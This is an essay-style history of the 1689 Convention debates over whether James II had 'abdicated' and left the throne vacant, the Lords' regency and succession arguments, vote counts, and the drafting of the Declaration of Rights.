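James's conduct was also too inconsistent to stand in for the imagined speech. In October 1688, before William landed, he had abolished the church commission, restored the fellows of Magdalen College and begun to return the old charters. He acted out of fear of invasion, and few people trusted him, but a king who reverses his illegal acts under pressure has not clearly announced that he will never govern by law. Treby's appeal to religion raised another problem, because if James was under an "invincible" obligation to break the law, it was hard to describe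 his doing so as a free choice to give up the crown.

Francis Turner, Bishop of Ely, questioned Somers's use of Grotius. Turner was one of the seven bishops whom James had prosecuted the previous summer and whom Somers had helped defend. He accepted that a king could abdicate tacitly, but said that Grotius made an exception for someone who yielded to circumstances or went away meaning to recover what he had left. He said that "Force or just Fear" ruled out abdication. The idea was familiar from Roman law, which would undo an act done under threats serious enough to frighten a steady person.

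Maynard replied that the Commons had described a different case, an attempt on the kingdom's religion and laws by a person who had renounced his trust. He compared James to a travelling companion who promises to help defend his fellow traveller and then "breaks my Head". Neither Maynard nor Treby tried to prove that James had left freely. Treby said that it did not matter whether he had, because his earlier actions showed in what spirit he went.

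Turner's own theory separated the right to rule from its exercise. A king might be unable to govern because of illness, infancy or, in Turner's view, a fixed belief in a false religion. Others would then have to govern for him, but he kept his right. Turner's example was Portugal, where the king's younger brother had recently taken over the administration while official documents were still issued in the king's name. He and several other peers were ready to accept that James had lost the exercise of power, or even that he had renounced the crown for himself alone. They wanted the Commons to explain what more "abdicated" meant. The Earl of Rochester asked them directly, and *The Debate at Large* records "a little Pause". The Commons then moved on to the vacancy of the throne without answering.

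### The original contract

The Lords had already agreed that James had broken the original contract, but some of their spokesmen disliked the phrase. The Earl of Clarendon said it was new to Parliament, did not appear in the law books or public records, and came from recent authors, "none of the best received". He also said the contract could not be the coronation oath, because an heir became king and was bound by the laws before his coronation.

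Treby replied that Richard Hooker, a respected Elizabethan theologian whom Charles I had recommended, had taught that government began by agreement. He added that the Lords could hardly reopen a clause they had voted for a week earlier. The second answer was more effective in debate, but it did not explain what James had agreed to or when.

Thompson (1987), in *Significant Silences in Locke's Two Treatises of Government*, distinguishes two ideas of contract in the politics of the time. In the philosophical idea, free people in a state of nature agree to form a society. Writers, most famously John Locke, reasoned from this about government in any country. The second idea came from English law and history. William Atwood, a Whig lawyer, wrote that forty Saxon rulers had contracted together to set up a limited monarchy, and that each later king renewed the contract through his coronation oath.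 Most English writers who appealed to the contract used the second idea or mixed the two.

The Lords consulted nine common lawyers, who, Thompson reports, did not deny that an original contract was consistent with English law. Most seem to have agreed with Sir Robert Atkyns that, if people were going to speak of one, the laws of the kingdom showed "what the contract is". On that view, breaking the contract meant little more than breaking important laws, so a peer could vote for the clause without accepting that the people had ever chosen their kings.

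Turner even used the contract against the Commons. He argued that its most basic term was that king, Lords and Commons made the laws together, including the law of succession. If the contract was with the king, his heirs and successors, one king's breach could not release his subjects from their allegiance to his heirs. Howard, by contrast, had used the contract to argue that a king could forfeit his crown and that power then returned to the people.

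### Whether James left freely

Everyone at the conference agreed that abdication was in some sense voluntary, so the evidence about James's departure mattered, even though the Commons' lawyers tried to avoid it.

The argument that James chose freely to leave is strongest for his first flight, on 11 December. William had just offered terms that would have let James stay in London while a parliament met, but James left without accepting them. Dolben pointed out that James left at night, away from his own guards, when nobody was detaining him. He also cited James's letter to the Earl of Feversham, although in it James said he was obliged to follow the queen. James had reasons to be afraid, since his officers were deserting and his father had gone from custody to the scaffold in 1649, but he was not yet a prisoner.

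James's treatment of the writs and the Great Seal showed that he left deliberately. Temple counted it as proof that James had abandoned the government, but it is at least as good evidence that he wanted to stop anyone else from governing lawfully without him. A king who is giving up his crown has no reason to prevent the next parliament from meeting. If James expected disorder to make people want him back, he had gone away "with a Purpose of seeking to Recover" what he left, which was the exception Turner had made.

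James came back within the week, and the peers at Whitehall stood aside for him, so his first flight can hardly count as a final renunciation.

James's removal from Whitehall is much harder to reconcile with a free choice. *Reflections on a Paper*, published in London in 1689 "by Authority", was the fullest defence of it and came from William's own side. William had sent an officer, Zuylestein, to tell James to stay at Rochester, but the two missed each other on the road. James meanwhile sent Feversham to invite William to St James's Palace. William consulted the lords with him at Windsor and decided that James should go to Ham House instead. He sent Dutch troops to take over the guard posts at Whitehall before James received the message.

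The troops arrived after ten at night on 17 December and had some difficulty getting James's guards to leave. The three lords carrying William's order reached James after midnight and found him in bed. The stated reasons for the move were the quiet of the City and James's safety, and the lords asked him to reach Ham by noon. James agreed, but then asked to go back to Rochester instead, and William's consent arrived before eight in the morning.

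The anonymous author argued that James could not have been surprised, since he had already been planning to offer to return to Rochester. The author also defended the lack of warning, saying it would have been crueller to negotiate over something James "was in no condition to deny". This defence was meant to show William's good manners, but it also amounts to an admission, in an authorised pamphlet, that James had no real choice about leaving his palace.

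William's men guarded James at Rochester but left him a way out, which William probably wanted him to take. Before he escaped on 23 December, James wrote a defence of his conduct, *His Majesties Reasons For withdrawing Himself from Rochester*, which the Folger Library's catalogue dates to 22 December. According to Marsh's Library, supporters printed it in London and reprinted it in Edinburgh and Dublin. James complained that foreign guards had taken over Whitehall without notice and that William had ordered him out of his own house. He said he was leaving to avoid imprisonment and would stay within call until the nation understood how it had been deceived.

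James was writing to persuade, and he may have exaggerated some of the danger. But the question was whether he had shown a will to give up the crown, and he had declared in a signed public statement that he had not. He also set out both parts of Turner's exception, fear and an intention to return. The Commons needed a departure that was both free and final. James had left more or less freely the first time but came back, and he left for good only after William had turned him out of his palace.

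Dolben argued that compulsion did not matter, because the resignations of Edward II and Richard II had counted as demises even though both kings acted under threat. Clarendon drew the opposite lesson from Richard's case. In 1399 Parliament had Richard's written resignation but feared it might be "the Effect of Fear", so it also deposed him formally. The Convention of 1689 had no written resignation from James and held no formal deposition.

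### What historians think the word meant

Historians have disagreed about whether members chose "abdicated" because it meant a voluntary act or because it could also mean deposition. J. P. Kenyon, in a 1974 essay and then in *Revolution Principles* (1977), took the first view, arguing that "abdicated" and "deserted" both implied that James had acted voluntarily, if not rationally. He thought later Whigs had read resistance and contract back into the debates, and that the Lords had deliberately kept their distance from contract theory. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the Lords' vote on 30 January to accept the contract clause unchanged.

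Thomas Slaughter challenged Kenyon in 1981, John Miller replied the next year, and Slaughter answered Miller in *‘Abdicate’ and ‘Contract’ Restored* (1985). Slaughter argued that some members believed they were deposing James and understood "abdicate" that way, while others, including some of the Lords, thought he had left of his own accord. In his view, the Convention deliberately chose ambiguous language so that neither group had to confront the other. He relied mainly on the conference and the resolutions that passed, and complained that Miller, like Kenyon, gave too much weight to isolated speeches in the Commons.

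Slaughter and Miller disagreed most sharply over Holt. Slaughter had quoted him as saying that the Commons used the word "abdicate" "because it [also] hath that signification". Slaughter had added the "also", which he argued brought out Holt's obvious meaning, that the word could describe a voluntary renunciation as well as something more forcible. Miller objected that Holt had discussed only one meaning. The 1695 text favours Miller. In it, Holt says that the Commons "do so use the Word", which most naturally means that they accepted the Lords' definition. The 1809 edition that Slaughter quoted lacks the "so".

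Slaughter's broader argument does not depend on that sentence. Maynard's phrase about a king who had "deposed himself" already combined the two ideas, and Howard spoke openly of forfeiture. Slaughter also cited a 1689 pamphlet about the conference that described the outcome in its title as the "deprivation" of James. But the grammar of the resolution limits his reading, because James is the subject of the verb and the government is what he abdicated. A member who believed that the nation had deposed James could still vote for the resolution, even though it was not worded that way.

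Thompson thinks both historians oversimplified by treating contract arguments as either Lockean or Hobbesian. His distinction between legal and philosophical contracts supports Slaughter's general point about ambiguity, because it shows that "original contract" was as flexible a term as "abdicated". The distinction also makes counting members' mentions of a contract a less reliable way to measure support for deposition.

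### In what sense it was a fiction

The claim that James had abdicated was a legal fiction only for members who did not believe it. Dolben and Sawyer seem to have believed that James really had given up the government when he left. If so, they may have been wrong about the facts, but they were not using a legal fiction.

Somers, Holt and Treby came closer to using a legal fiction. They admitted that James had made no declaration of abdication, but argued that the law should treat his conduct as a renunciation "as fully as if it had been done by express Words", as Somers put it. Lawyers often infer intention from conduct, and there was nothing false in their account of how James had ruled. The fiction was that he had decided to stop being king, when he had said in print that he meant to return.

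For Howard, and probably for Maynard, the fiction went further. They thought James had lost the crown because he misused it, and "abdicated" presented that judgement as his own act. This was useful to anyone who had sworn never to resist a king. A review of *The Glorious Revolution and the Continuity of Law* in the *London Review of Books* says the Revolution's leaders did something similar when they outlawed the dispensing power, claiming to restore old law while putting a new restraint on the crown.

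James and his supporters had no reason to treat the statement as true and simply considered it false. The peers who had argued for "deserted" had told the Commons that abdication required a voluntary and express act, and that James had not performed one. But on 6 February, after the conference, the House of Lords accepted "abdicated".

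## The claim that the throne was vacant

The Lords objected more to the clause "that the Throne is thereby vacant" than to the word "abdicated" before it. At the conference of 6 February, Nottingham said the clause was the main reason they had objected to the word. He asked to settle the vacancy first, since the Houses would then easily find a word for what James had done. According to *The Debate at Large*, Treby refused to debate the vacancy, a conclusion, before its premises.

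The vacancy clause mattered because, as Pollexfen had told the Commons, an ordinary demise of the crown would have left the Convention with nothing to decide. A vacancy meant that James no longer held the crown and that it had not passed to anyone else. Some person or body would then have to choose the next ruler, and the Lords thought that would make the monarchy elective.

The Lords insisted in their reasons of 5 February that the monarchy was hereditary and that no act of the king alone could "bar or destroy" the right of his heirs (Commons Journal, via British History Online). If James no longer held the throne, they argued, people already owed allegiance to the next in line.

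The Commons had given three reasons of their own the day before. They argued that deserting the government meant deserting the throne. They also said that the Lords had already admitted the vacancy by asking William to govern and by sitting in an assembly that he had summoned. Finally, they argued that subjects owe allegiance to whoever gives them royal protection, and nobody was now giving it. This last argument went further than the judges had gone in Calvin's case. It was also hard to reconcile with the law's treatment of Charles II as king throughout his exile, when he had protected nobody in England.

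### The possible settlements

By late January, the Convention was choosing between four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main supporters | Legal argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regency in James's name | Nottingham, Clarendon, Rochester and most of the bishops | James keeps the crown, but somebody else governs. | James had not consented and was able to govern. |
| Mary alone | The Earl of Danby and his followers | The crown has already passed to her. | She had a half-brother, and she did not want to reign alone. |
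| William alone | Some of William's supporters | The throne is vacant and the Houses can fill it. | Mary and Anne were both ahead of him in the succession. |
| William and Mary together | Most Whigs | The throne is vacant and the Houses can fill it. | William would still be king ahead of his turn. |

Archbishop Sancroft privately thought a regency the best solution, and his circle also favoured one. *John Evelyn's Diary 1689* records that Evelyn found five bishops, Clarendon and Ailesbury with Sancroft on 15 January. Sancroft never took his seat in the Convention, so Nottingham had to propose the regency for him.

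The plan's great attraction was that it respected the oaths of allegiance. People could obey a regent and still call James their king, as their predecessors had done with Henry VI when he was a child. But Henry had been too young to govern, whereas James was an adult who wanted to govern and had a powerful ally in France.

On 29 January the Lords considered whether a regency "under the Style of King James the Second" for the rest of James's life was the safest way to protect the Protestant religion and the laws. The Journal of the House of Lords gives this wording but no voting figures. Nottingham cited resolutions from Edward III's reign to argue that nobody could judge the king and that the king could not abdicate. But at the conference eight days later, he said that a king could renounce the crown, even by his actions.

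Danby and Halifax spoke against the regency, and the Lords narrowly rejected it. Turberville's *The House of Lords in the Reign of William III* gives the vote as 51 to 49 from Clarendon's diary and 51 to 48 from the House of Lords manuscripts. Preston History's *February 1689* shows that a diarist named Bellingham had heard the second figure by 1 February. Clarendon named the regency's 49 supporters, who included 12 of the 14 bishops present. On either count, the motion would have passed if two opponents had changed sides.

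### How the Lords voted

Danby's small group held the deciding votes. He thought James was no longer king, so his followers helped the Whigs defeat the proposal for a regency. He also thought Mary was already queen, so they helped the Tories defeat the claim that the throne was vacant.

On 31 January the Whig peers expected to lose the vote on the vacancy, so they tried to replace the clause with a declaration that William and Mary were king and queen. This still implied a vacancy, because William could not be king by descent and would have to be chosen. Macaulay, in *The History of England from the Accession*, says the peers rejected the declaration by 52 votes to 47 and the vacancy clause by 55 to 41. Turberville puts the majority against the vacancy clause at eleven.

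| Date | Question before the Lords | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | A regency in James's name | 49 or 48 | 51 | Turberville |
| 30 January | That James broke the original contract | 54 | 43 | Turberville |
| 31 January | To declare William and Mary king and queen | 47 | 52 | *The History of England from the Accession* |
| 31 January | That the throne is vacant | 41 | 55 | *The History of England from the Accession* |
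| 6 February | To accept both "abdicated" and the vacancy | 65 or 62 | 45 or 47 | Turberville |

The Lords refused both phrases again on 4 February. The Journal of the House of Lords gives no figures for that day, but lists 39 peers who formally dissented, including Halifax, who was presiding.

The Commons were much less divided. On 5 February they voted by 282 to 151 to keep the vacancy clause. Turberville misprints the larger figure as 181 and so describes the majority as small. The majority was nearly two to one, but the minority was large for a House that had agreed to the original resolution in committee without a division.

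### Whether James was still king

The Commons sent 23 spokesmen to the conference and the Lords sent 16. All the Lords' spokesmen except the Earl of Oxford appear on Clarendon's list of those who had voted for a regency. This put them in an awkward position, because a regency required James to still be king, but their best argument against a vacancy was that his heir had already succeeded him.

In their written reasons, they said that only James's "Exercise of the Government" had ceased, but also that subjects might now owe allegiance to his successor.

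William Sacheverell, a Whig MP, attacked the idea that James had given up only the exercise of government. If that were so, he said, James "continues in the Office, and is King still", and everything the Convention had done was "not Justifiable". Its members had met without their king's summons and put another man in charge of his government. Appointing a regent would not solve this, because they had no right to do that without James's consent either. Even if James died, the succession would be uncertain.

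Pollexfen added that the law did not separate a government from its exercise. If the king granted someone the government of Jamaica, he said, nobody would deny that the grant included the exercise of that government. He concluded that taking the exercise of power from a king was as great a crime as taking his crown. And if James still had the right to rule, "we cannot in Justice agree to keep him from it".

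The objection was too sweeping as a general rule, since others had governed for Henry VI when he could not do so himself, and he had remained king. But it was a serious objection in James's case, because he was capable of governing and the Lords had promised to secure the nation against his return.

Nottingham said they were discussing only whether the throne was vacant. He did not defend the regency, and asked the Commons to suppose James had no right left and "go on to the next step". Sacheverell refused, saying that his task was to defend the vote and that it was pointless to discuss James's heirs while the Lords would not say whether James himself was still king.

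### Whether a living king could have an heir

Clarendon pressed the Commons on how far the vacancy extended. The Commons had said in their written reasons that they need not prove the throne vacant "as to any other Person", which suggested that they meant to set aside James's family as well. He argued that if James was no longer king, his place belonged to "those that should have come if he were dead".

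Maynard replied with a maxim from the law of inheritance, *nemo est haeres viventis*, "nobody is the heir of a living person". A man's eldest son may expect to inherit his land, but has no right to it as heir until his father dies. James was alive, so in law he had no heir. Maynard said that any heir he did have was *in nubibus*, in the clouds.

The Earl of Pembroke answered that they should treat the case as a demise, because James was "dead in Law". He pointed out that Charles II had been abroad when his father died but still succeeded at once. Maynard replied that Charles I really had died, but that the crown could not pass by inheritance while James was alive.

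Nottingham then argued that the law should treat a civil death, meaning the loss of a person's legal existence, like a natural death. English law had long done this in other cases, such as when a man became a monk and his heir could inherit as though he had died. The crown had also passed to a living king's heir in 1327, when Edward III succeeded his father, Edward II. If Maynard's maxim applied strictly to the crown, even an express resignation would leave the throne empty.

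Nottingham also asked what would happen when James died, and the Commons had no ready answer. If the new ruler's heirs kept the crown, the Convention would have permanently changed the line of succession. If the crown went back to James's heir, the new ruler would in effect have held it only for James's lifetime.

Maynard's practical arguments were stronger. He said that no court could enforce a debt or punish a crime without a recognised ruler, and he repeatedly asked the Lords to say who was king.

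Pembroke thought it was possible to know that somebody held the throne without knowing who. He asked the Commons to imagine being told that a certain man was in a room. If they went in and found two men, and could not tell which was the right one, they would not conclude that he was not there.

Treby also gave the example of Richard III, who had imprisoned the two sons of his brother Edward IV. Suppose, Treby said, that Richard had kept them so long that no living witness could tell which was the elder. One of them must have the better right, but the country would still have to choose between them. Nottingham replied that one of the brothers would still be king, so the throne would not be vacant.

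Pembroke and Nottingham were right on the legal question. A disputed inheritance still belongs to someone, and the usual way to settle the dispute is to examine the evidence. Treby's argument relied on a hypothetical case in which every witness was dead, but the disputed birth had taken place less than eight months earlier. Still, an unidentified monarch could not sign an order or appoint a judge.

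The two sides also disagreed about what "elective" meant. Maynard said that filling one vacancy would not make the crown "perpetually Elective". Clarendon asked why later generations should not claim the same freedom, and Nottingham said that no promise to respect the hereditary line in future could be stronger than their existing obligation.

### Treason and the standing of the two Houses

Nottingham had also defended the Lords' decision to put William in charge of the government. He said that in the king's absence the peers were the kingdom's great council and could have done this without the Commons.

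Sir Robert Howard asked whether the members of the Convention would have met without a summons from the heir and advised William to take over if James had left a known and undisputed one. He feared that they would all have been "guilty of High-Treason" if they had. He argued that they could defend what they had done only by admitting that the throne was vacant.

This was partly a warning, since many peers had signed the Christmas Day addresses. It gave them a strong reason to want a vacancy but did not prove that there was one. It also did not cover everything they had done, since they had begun meeting at William's request before James left England. Nottingham later said he had meant only that the Lords could advise in an emergency, not that the government itself passed to them.

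Near the end of the conference, he raised a deeper objection. The Lords and Commons, he said, were "knit together in their common Head", the king. He asked by what law the two Houses still existed if there was no king. If one part of the constitution had dissolved, he saw no reason why the rest should survive. And if the Houses could choose a king, they could presumably choose to have none.

The ordinary rules supported Nottingham, because a parliament then ended automatically when the king died. A vacant throne therefore seemed to remove the authority of the bodies that proposed to fill it. The argument also applied to him, since he was speaking for a House that no king had summoned.

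Paul Foley, a Whig MP, asked what would happen if the whole royal family died. He argued that the Lords and Commons would have to provide a new king, because the country would still need a government and they would be the only visible parts of the old one. He thought they were in much the same position if the successor was unknown. But the Lords' whole objection in 1689 was that somebody had a better right to the throne, which nobody would have in Foley's example.

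Other members of the Commons appealed to more general principles. Sir Thomas Lee thought that the original contract must have left the nation some power to deal with extraordinary cases. Howard cited the maxim that the safety of the people is the supreme law, and Maynard appealed to the law of nature. These arguments could justify forming a new government in an emergency, but they did not show that existing English law allowed the Convention to do so.

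### The precedent of 1399

The Lords had objected that the word "abdicated" was unknown to English law. Somers pointed out that they could not say the same of "vacant", because it appeared in the official parliamentary record of Richard II's removal in 1399.

According to Somers, the record showed that Parliament received Richard's signed resignation, described the royal seat as vacant, and had the resignation read in Latin and English in Westminster Hall. The Lords and Commons accepted it. They then heard formal charges against Richard, deposed him, and again called the kingdom vacant. Henry, Duke of Lancaster, stood up and claimed the crown. The two Houses consented, and the archbishop led him to the throne as Henry IV. According to the record, public officers had lost their authority during the vacancy and needed new commissions.

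Rochester replied that this proved the Lords' point, because Parliament had declared a vacancy and then immediately chosen a man who was not the next heir. He added that nobody had called the throne vacant when Charles II died, because his heir succeeded at once. In Poland, he said, a king's death did leave a vacancy, because the Poles elected their kings.

Clarendon objected that a later parliament had annulled the proceedings of 1399. In 1461, the first year of Edward IV's reign, an act traced the royal line from Henry III and declared Henry IV a usurper. It held that after Richard's death the crown had belonged to the Earl of March, whose claim had passed to Edward. Clarendon argued that this act carried more authority because it was later.

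Treby answered by citing a still later act. When Henry VII took the throne in 1485, his first parliament set aside the acts and convictions against the Lancastrian line. Treby said that this act had "consequently" repealed Edward IV's act and restored the record of 1399, and that nobody had repealed Henry's act since. The two sides presented the following chain of authority.

| Reign | What Parliament did | Effect on the precedent |
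|---|---|---|
| Henry IV, 1399 | Declared the throne vacant and accepted Henry | Created it |
| Edward IV, 1461 | Condemned Henry IV as a usurper | Annulled it |
| Henry VII, 1485 | Set aside acts against the Lancastrians | Restored it, according to Treby |

"Consequently" suggests that Treby was drawing an inference, but an act clearing a family of its convictions need not revive every proceeding by which that family had gained power. Pembroke also had doubts. Henry VII had a good claim through his wife, Elizabeth of York, but Pembroke thought Henry's own descent from Henry IV gave him only a usurper's title. Treby replied that Henry VII had refused to rule in his wife's right and had given her no share in the government. He also warned that if only acts of kings in the direct line were valid, England would lose most of its statutes.

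Even if Treby was right about 1485, the precedent did not fully support the Commons' claim. James had neither resigned nor been formally deposed, and Henry IV had claimed to inherit from Henry III. Nottingham argued that the throne had therefore been vacant only of Richard II, leaving it open to whoever claimed to be next by descent. He said usurpers had always felt obliged to invent a hereditary title, and cited Richard III, who had declared his nephews illegitimate before taking the crown.

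Turner and Pembroke thought old interruptions in the succession no longer counted as precedents. Turner knew of seven between William the Conqueror and Henry VIII, but all came before the statutory oaths to the king, "his heirs and successors". Sir Richard Temple replied that an older oath of fidelity, which every man over sixteen was supposed to take, had been just as binding.

At the end of the conference, Giles Eyre, another member of the Commons, said that Somers had cited the precedent of 1399 only to show that "vacant" was not a new word. It was good evidence for that. But Howard and Treby had also used it to argue that the Houses could fill the throne, and for that purpose it was an awkward precedent, because a later parliament had condemned the 1399 change of dynasty as usurpation.

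### Pembroke's lawful route

Pembroke offered the Commons a way to settle the crown without declaring a vacancy. He wanted the Convention to have "the Legal Successor declared and proclaimed". This ruler would then summon a parliament in the normal way, which could settle everything else by statute. Pembroke warned that an act made under a king *de facto*, who merely possessed the throne, was void against a king *de jure*, who had the legal right to it.

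Pembroke thought that the order of succession could be altered. When Temple mentioned that Elizabeth I had succeeded despite a statute against her, Pembroke cited an Elizabethan act that punished anyone who denied Parliament's power to settle the succession. But he argued that this power belonged to a full parliament and that the two Houses could not use it by themselves. Clarendon and Nottingham agreed.

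This was the most lawful plan proposed at the conference. It would have produced proper writs and royal assent, and the Convention would only have had to recognise a monarch, not choose one. But it would have taken several more weeks, and William was pressing for a quick decision.

The greater problem was deciding whom to proclaim. Pembroke said that James had an heir, "let him be who he will", but a proclamation had to name the monarch.

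### The Prince of Wales

Under the ordinary rules of succession, the heir was James Francis Edward, James II's infant son. Those who thought the child was an impostor regarded Mary as the heir. Neither House had held the inquiry into the birth that William had promised.

None of the main speakers at the conference named the prince. Howard said that some people had "pretended to" an heir male, about whom there were "different Opinions", and asked whether the country had to go without a government until it learned the truth. Treby teased the peers by pointing out that they were the proper witnesses to royal births. If they had known who was on the throne, he said, the Commons would certainly have heard the name from them.

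Danby's supporters argued that the prince should lose his claim by default, without an inquiry, because James and the queen had taken him and the key witnesses to France. A party who fails to appear in court loses in the same way. But no court had heard the case, and an infant could hardly be at fault for being carried abroad. The Convention did not formally adopt this argument.

Members could also pass over him on religious grounds. On 29 January both Houses had agreed, without opposition, that experience had shown a Catholic ruler to be unsafe for Protestant England. Howard told the Lords that by supporting this vote they had already limited the succession.

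Pembroke understood the vote only as a decision to deal with the matter later by statute. Nottingham asked whether anyone thought it had legally excluded the Spanish royal family from the English succession, and said that no vote of one House or both could change the law. He was right that the vote had no such legal force. James was already a Catholic when he inherited the crown four years earlier, and no act passed since then had disqualified his son because he was likely to grow up Catholic.

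The vacancy clause let the Houses fill the throne without deciding whether the prince was James's son, because it treated the throne as vacant for every possible heir. Members could vote for the clause whether or not they believed the story that the baby had been smuggled in. An inquiry into his birth might have found in his favour, which would have left the Convention with an infant king in France, under his father's control.

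The drawback of declaring the throne vacant was that the Convention never answered the prince's claim. It also had to proceed as if Mary had not already inherited the throne, although her place in the succession was one of the best arguments for giving her and William the crown.

### Why the Lords gave way

The outcome depended less on the conference than on what William and Mary would accept. Danby had offered to support Mary as sole queen, but she told him she would reign only with her husband and was displeased that anyone had tried to make her his rival.

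William had mostly kept out of the debates, but before the conference he told several leading peers that he would not be regent or hold power merely as the queen's husband. If the Convention preferred another settlement, he said, he would "go back to Holland, and meddle no more in your affairs" (quoted in History Moments, *The Glorious Revolution*, 2011).

This left the Tory peers without a workable alternative. They could not make Mary queen against her will, and they had no other plausible regent. If William left with his army, James might return with French help, and many of the peers had reason to fear what he would do to them. Princess Anne removed another obstacle by agreeing that William could keep the crown for life, even if Mary died first.

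Crowds near Parliament had also put pressure on Tory peers, insulting them as they came and went, until William acted to stop them. Several peers who had supported a regency now thought that any government was better than none. Nottingham would not change his own vote, but admitted he was glad that others had fewer scruples.

Clarendon left the conference believing that the Lords had had "by far the better of the argument", and on the law of succession he had good grounds. He was dismayed when the Lords then debated whether to give in. Halifax argued from necessity, saying that the crown would be elective only this once and would then return to its hereditary course.

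The peers accepted both the word "abdicated" and the claim that the throne was vacant by 65 votes to 45, according to the House of Lords manuscripts. Clarendon's diary gives the vote as 62 to 47. Turberville considers the first count more reliable.

If the figures for 31 January are also right, votes against the vacancy had fallen by ten while votes in favour had risen by 24, so new arrivals mattered as well as changes of mind. The new arrivals included the Earls of Lincoln and Carlisle, who seldom attended. The Bishop of Durham, who had been waiting for a ship to take him abroad, also voted with the majority in the hope of a pardon.

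Turberville names five men who stayed away, all former supporters of a regency or their allies, including the Earl of Chesterfield and Lord Ferrers. But the Journal of the House of Lords marks both as present that day and lists them among the Lords' spokesmen at the conference, so they probably left before the vote. Turberville also says that the Dukes of Grafton and Northumberland changed sides, but the journal lists both among the 38 peers who formally dissented.

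The Lords then resolved, without counting votes, that William and Mary should be declared king and queen. Clarendon thought that about forty peers would have voted against it.

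## The offer of the crown and the Declaration of Rights

The Lords voted on 6 February to declare William and Mary king and queen, but did not decide which of the two would govern or who would succeed them. The Commons settled both points over the next two days and attached a statement of the nation's rights. After further bargaining between the Houses, William and Mary received the whole document, the Declaration of Rights, on 13 February.

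### Who would reign and who would govern

Giving William and Mary equal power posed an obvious difficulty. In the debate that Grey reports, Temple warned that every letter and dispatch would have to come from both of them. Holt imagined William commanding one thing and Mary another, and asked "who shall be obeyed?" He wanted William alone to govern while both were alive. He also opposed making William merely the queen's consort, because William would become a private person again if Mary died first.

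Holt saw a further problem in the Lords' bare vote. A man summoned to the House of Lords by a writ with no stated limit passed his seat to his heirs. He argued that a crown given to William without limit would likewise pass to William's heirs, including any children by a later wife. Stating the terms would prevent this and stop people from arguing that Mary had simply inherited the crown.

The Commons Journal for 12 February, available at British History Online, records the final terms. William and Mary would hold the crown for their lives, and the survivor would keep it. While both lived, William alone would exercise royal power, in both their names. The crown would then pass to Mary's children, next to Anne and her children, and finally to William's children by any other wife.

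| Person | By inheritance | Under the Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| James Francis Edward | King, if he was James's son | Not mentioned |
| Mary | Sole queen with full power, if he was not | Joint queen, with no power to govern while William lived |
| Anne | Queen after Mary, if Mary left no children | Queen after both Mary and William, if Mary left no children |
| William | King only if the lines of Mary and Anne failed | King at once and for life, with sole power to govern |
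| William's children by another wife | After Anne's line | After Anne's line |

Leaving aside the infant prince, the Convention changed the hereditary order only to benefit William. For as long as he lived, Mary gave up her power and Anne her place in the succession. As a result, when Mary died childless in 1694, William reigned alone until 1702.

Sir Thomas Clarges wanted Mary to govern in her own right whenever William was abroad. Treby and Pollexfen replied that the law already allowed a king to appoint a deputy. In 1690 Parliament came round to Clarges's view and passed an act letting Mary govern during William's absences.

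When the Houses proclaimed the new reign, they declared that the people owed William and Mary allegiance "from henceforward". They did not backdate the reign to James's departure, whereas lawyers had backdated Charles II's to his father's death. By the Convention's own account, England had therefore had an interregnum of at least seven weeks.

### From reform programme to old law

The statement of rights began as a more ambitious plan. On 29 January Lord Falkland urged the Commons to decide what powers a king should have before they chose one. William Garroway thought the Prince of Orange could not object if they made "conditions". The members, sitting as a committee of the whole House, resolved to secure their religion, laws and liberties before filling the throne. Pollexfen then objected, "A Law you cannot make till you have a King", and added that a king, once crowned, might refuse to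 pass their proposals (British History Online). The Commons nevertheless appointed a smaller committee to list the points that most needed securing.

By 2 February the Commons had approved 28 "heads", or points, which the Commons Journal at British History Online lists in full. Some condemned James's actions, and others called for reforms such as protecting judges from dismissal at the king's pleasure, limiting how long a parliament could last, giving Protestant dissenters freedom of worship and changing the rules for treason trials.

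The Commons then changed the form of the document, which met Pollexfen's objection. On 4 February they told their committee to separate the heads that needed new laws from those "declaratory of ancient Rights". Four days later they attached only the ancient rights to the offer of the crown, as the Journal at British History Online records. The two Houses could not legislate without a king, and the act of 1661 made it an offence to claim that they could. But they could state what they believed the law already was. Sacheverell therefore denied that the document was "a new Limitation of the Crown".

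The finished Declaration opens with thirteen complaints. Eight concern James's own acts, including his use of the dispensing power, his prosecution of the bishops and his peacetime army. The other five concern juries, bail, fines and punishments "of late Years" and do not name a king. Several abuses had begun under Charles II. As John Howe told the Commons, the door was opened in Charles's time and "the goods were stolen in James II's time".

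The Declaration of Rights follows its complaints with the statement that James had abdicated and left the throne vacant, and then gives a short account of William's letters and the election. The Houses then declared thirteen rights, most of them in answer to one of the complaints, and offered William and Mary the crown.

The Declaration of Rights omits two of the three grounds in the resolution of 28 January. It mentions neither the original contract nor James's departure from the kingdom. It gives a long account of his misgovernment and then simply states that he had abdicated.

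### How old the rights were

Some of the thirteen rights restated law that few people disputed, but others settled open questions in Parliament's favour. For example, the Houses declared that keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent was "against Law", but the Militia Act of 1661 had put all armed forces under the king's sole command. Sir Thomas Lee had complained on 29 January of a lawyers' opinion that a king could raise any army he could pay for. He thought the opinion "must be exploded", which implies that people still took it seriously.

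The right to bear arms changed during drafting. The head of 2 February was a political demand that Protestants should keep arms because public safety required it. In the next version, this became a right to "provide and keep Arms" for their common defence. The final text said Protestants could have arms "suitable to their Conditions, as allowed by Law", which limited the right to what the law already permitted.

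The Commons removed the proposed reforms before William and Mary received the Declaration, and all thirteen of its rights are in the Bill of Rights. The review in the London Review of Books incorrectly suggests that the Declaration also contained numerous new rights which Parliament left out of the Bill.

### The dispensing power

The dispensing power shows how hard it was to present a disputed point as settled law. Dispensing with a statute exempted particular people from it, whereas suspending it stopped it from applying to anyone. In 1686 the judges upheld the dispensing power in *Godden v. Hales*, a collusive lawsuit about Sir Edward Hales, a Catholic whom James had excused from the Test Act. Richard Kay considers that judgment perfectly orthodox, though the reviewer of his book in the *London Review of Books* is less sure.

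The Commons' first drafts condemned both powers outright. The Lords wanted to remove the general condemnation of dispensing because many people held royal grants that depended on the dispensing power. These grants contained a *non obstante* clause, which made them valid "notwithstanding" some statute. If dispensing had always been illegal, the grants might be worthless.

Members of the Commons recognised the danger. Finch said that condemning every dispensation could "undo many persons". Holt thought dispensing had "no solid foundation in Law" but admitted that saying so might cancel all the grants. He would qualify the word "dispensing" but not drop it, because the practice had been "the great and crying Grievance of the Nation" and, he argued, excusing one person led to suspending the law for everyone. Maynard, worried about time, would have accepted the Lords' changes and left the question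 to another parliament.

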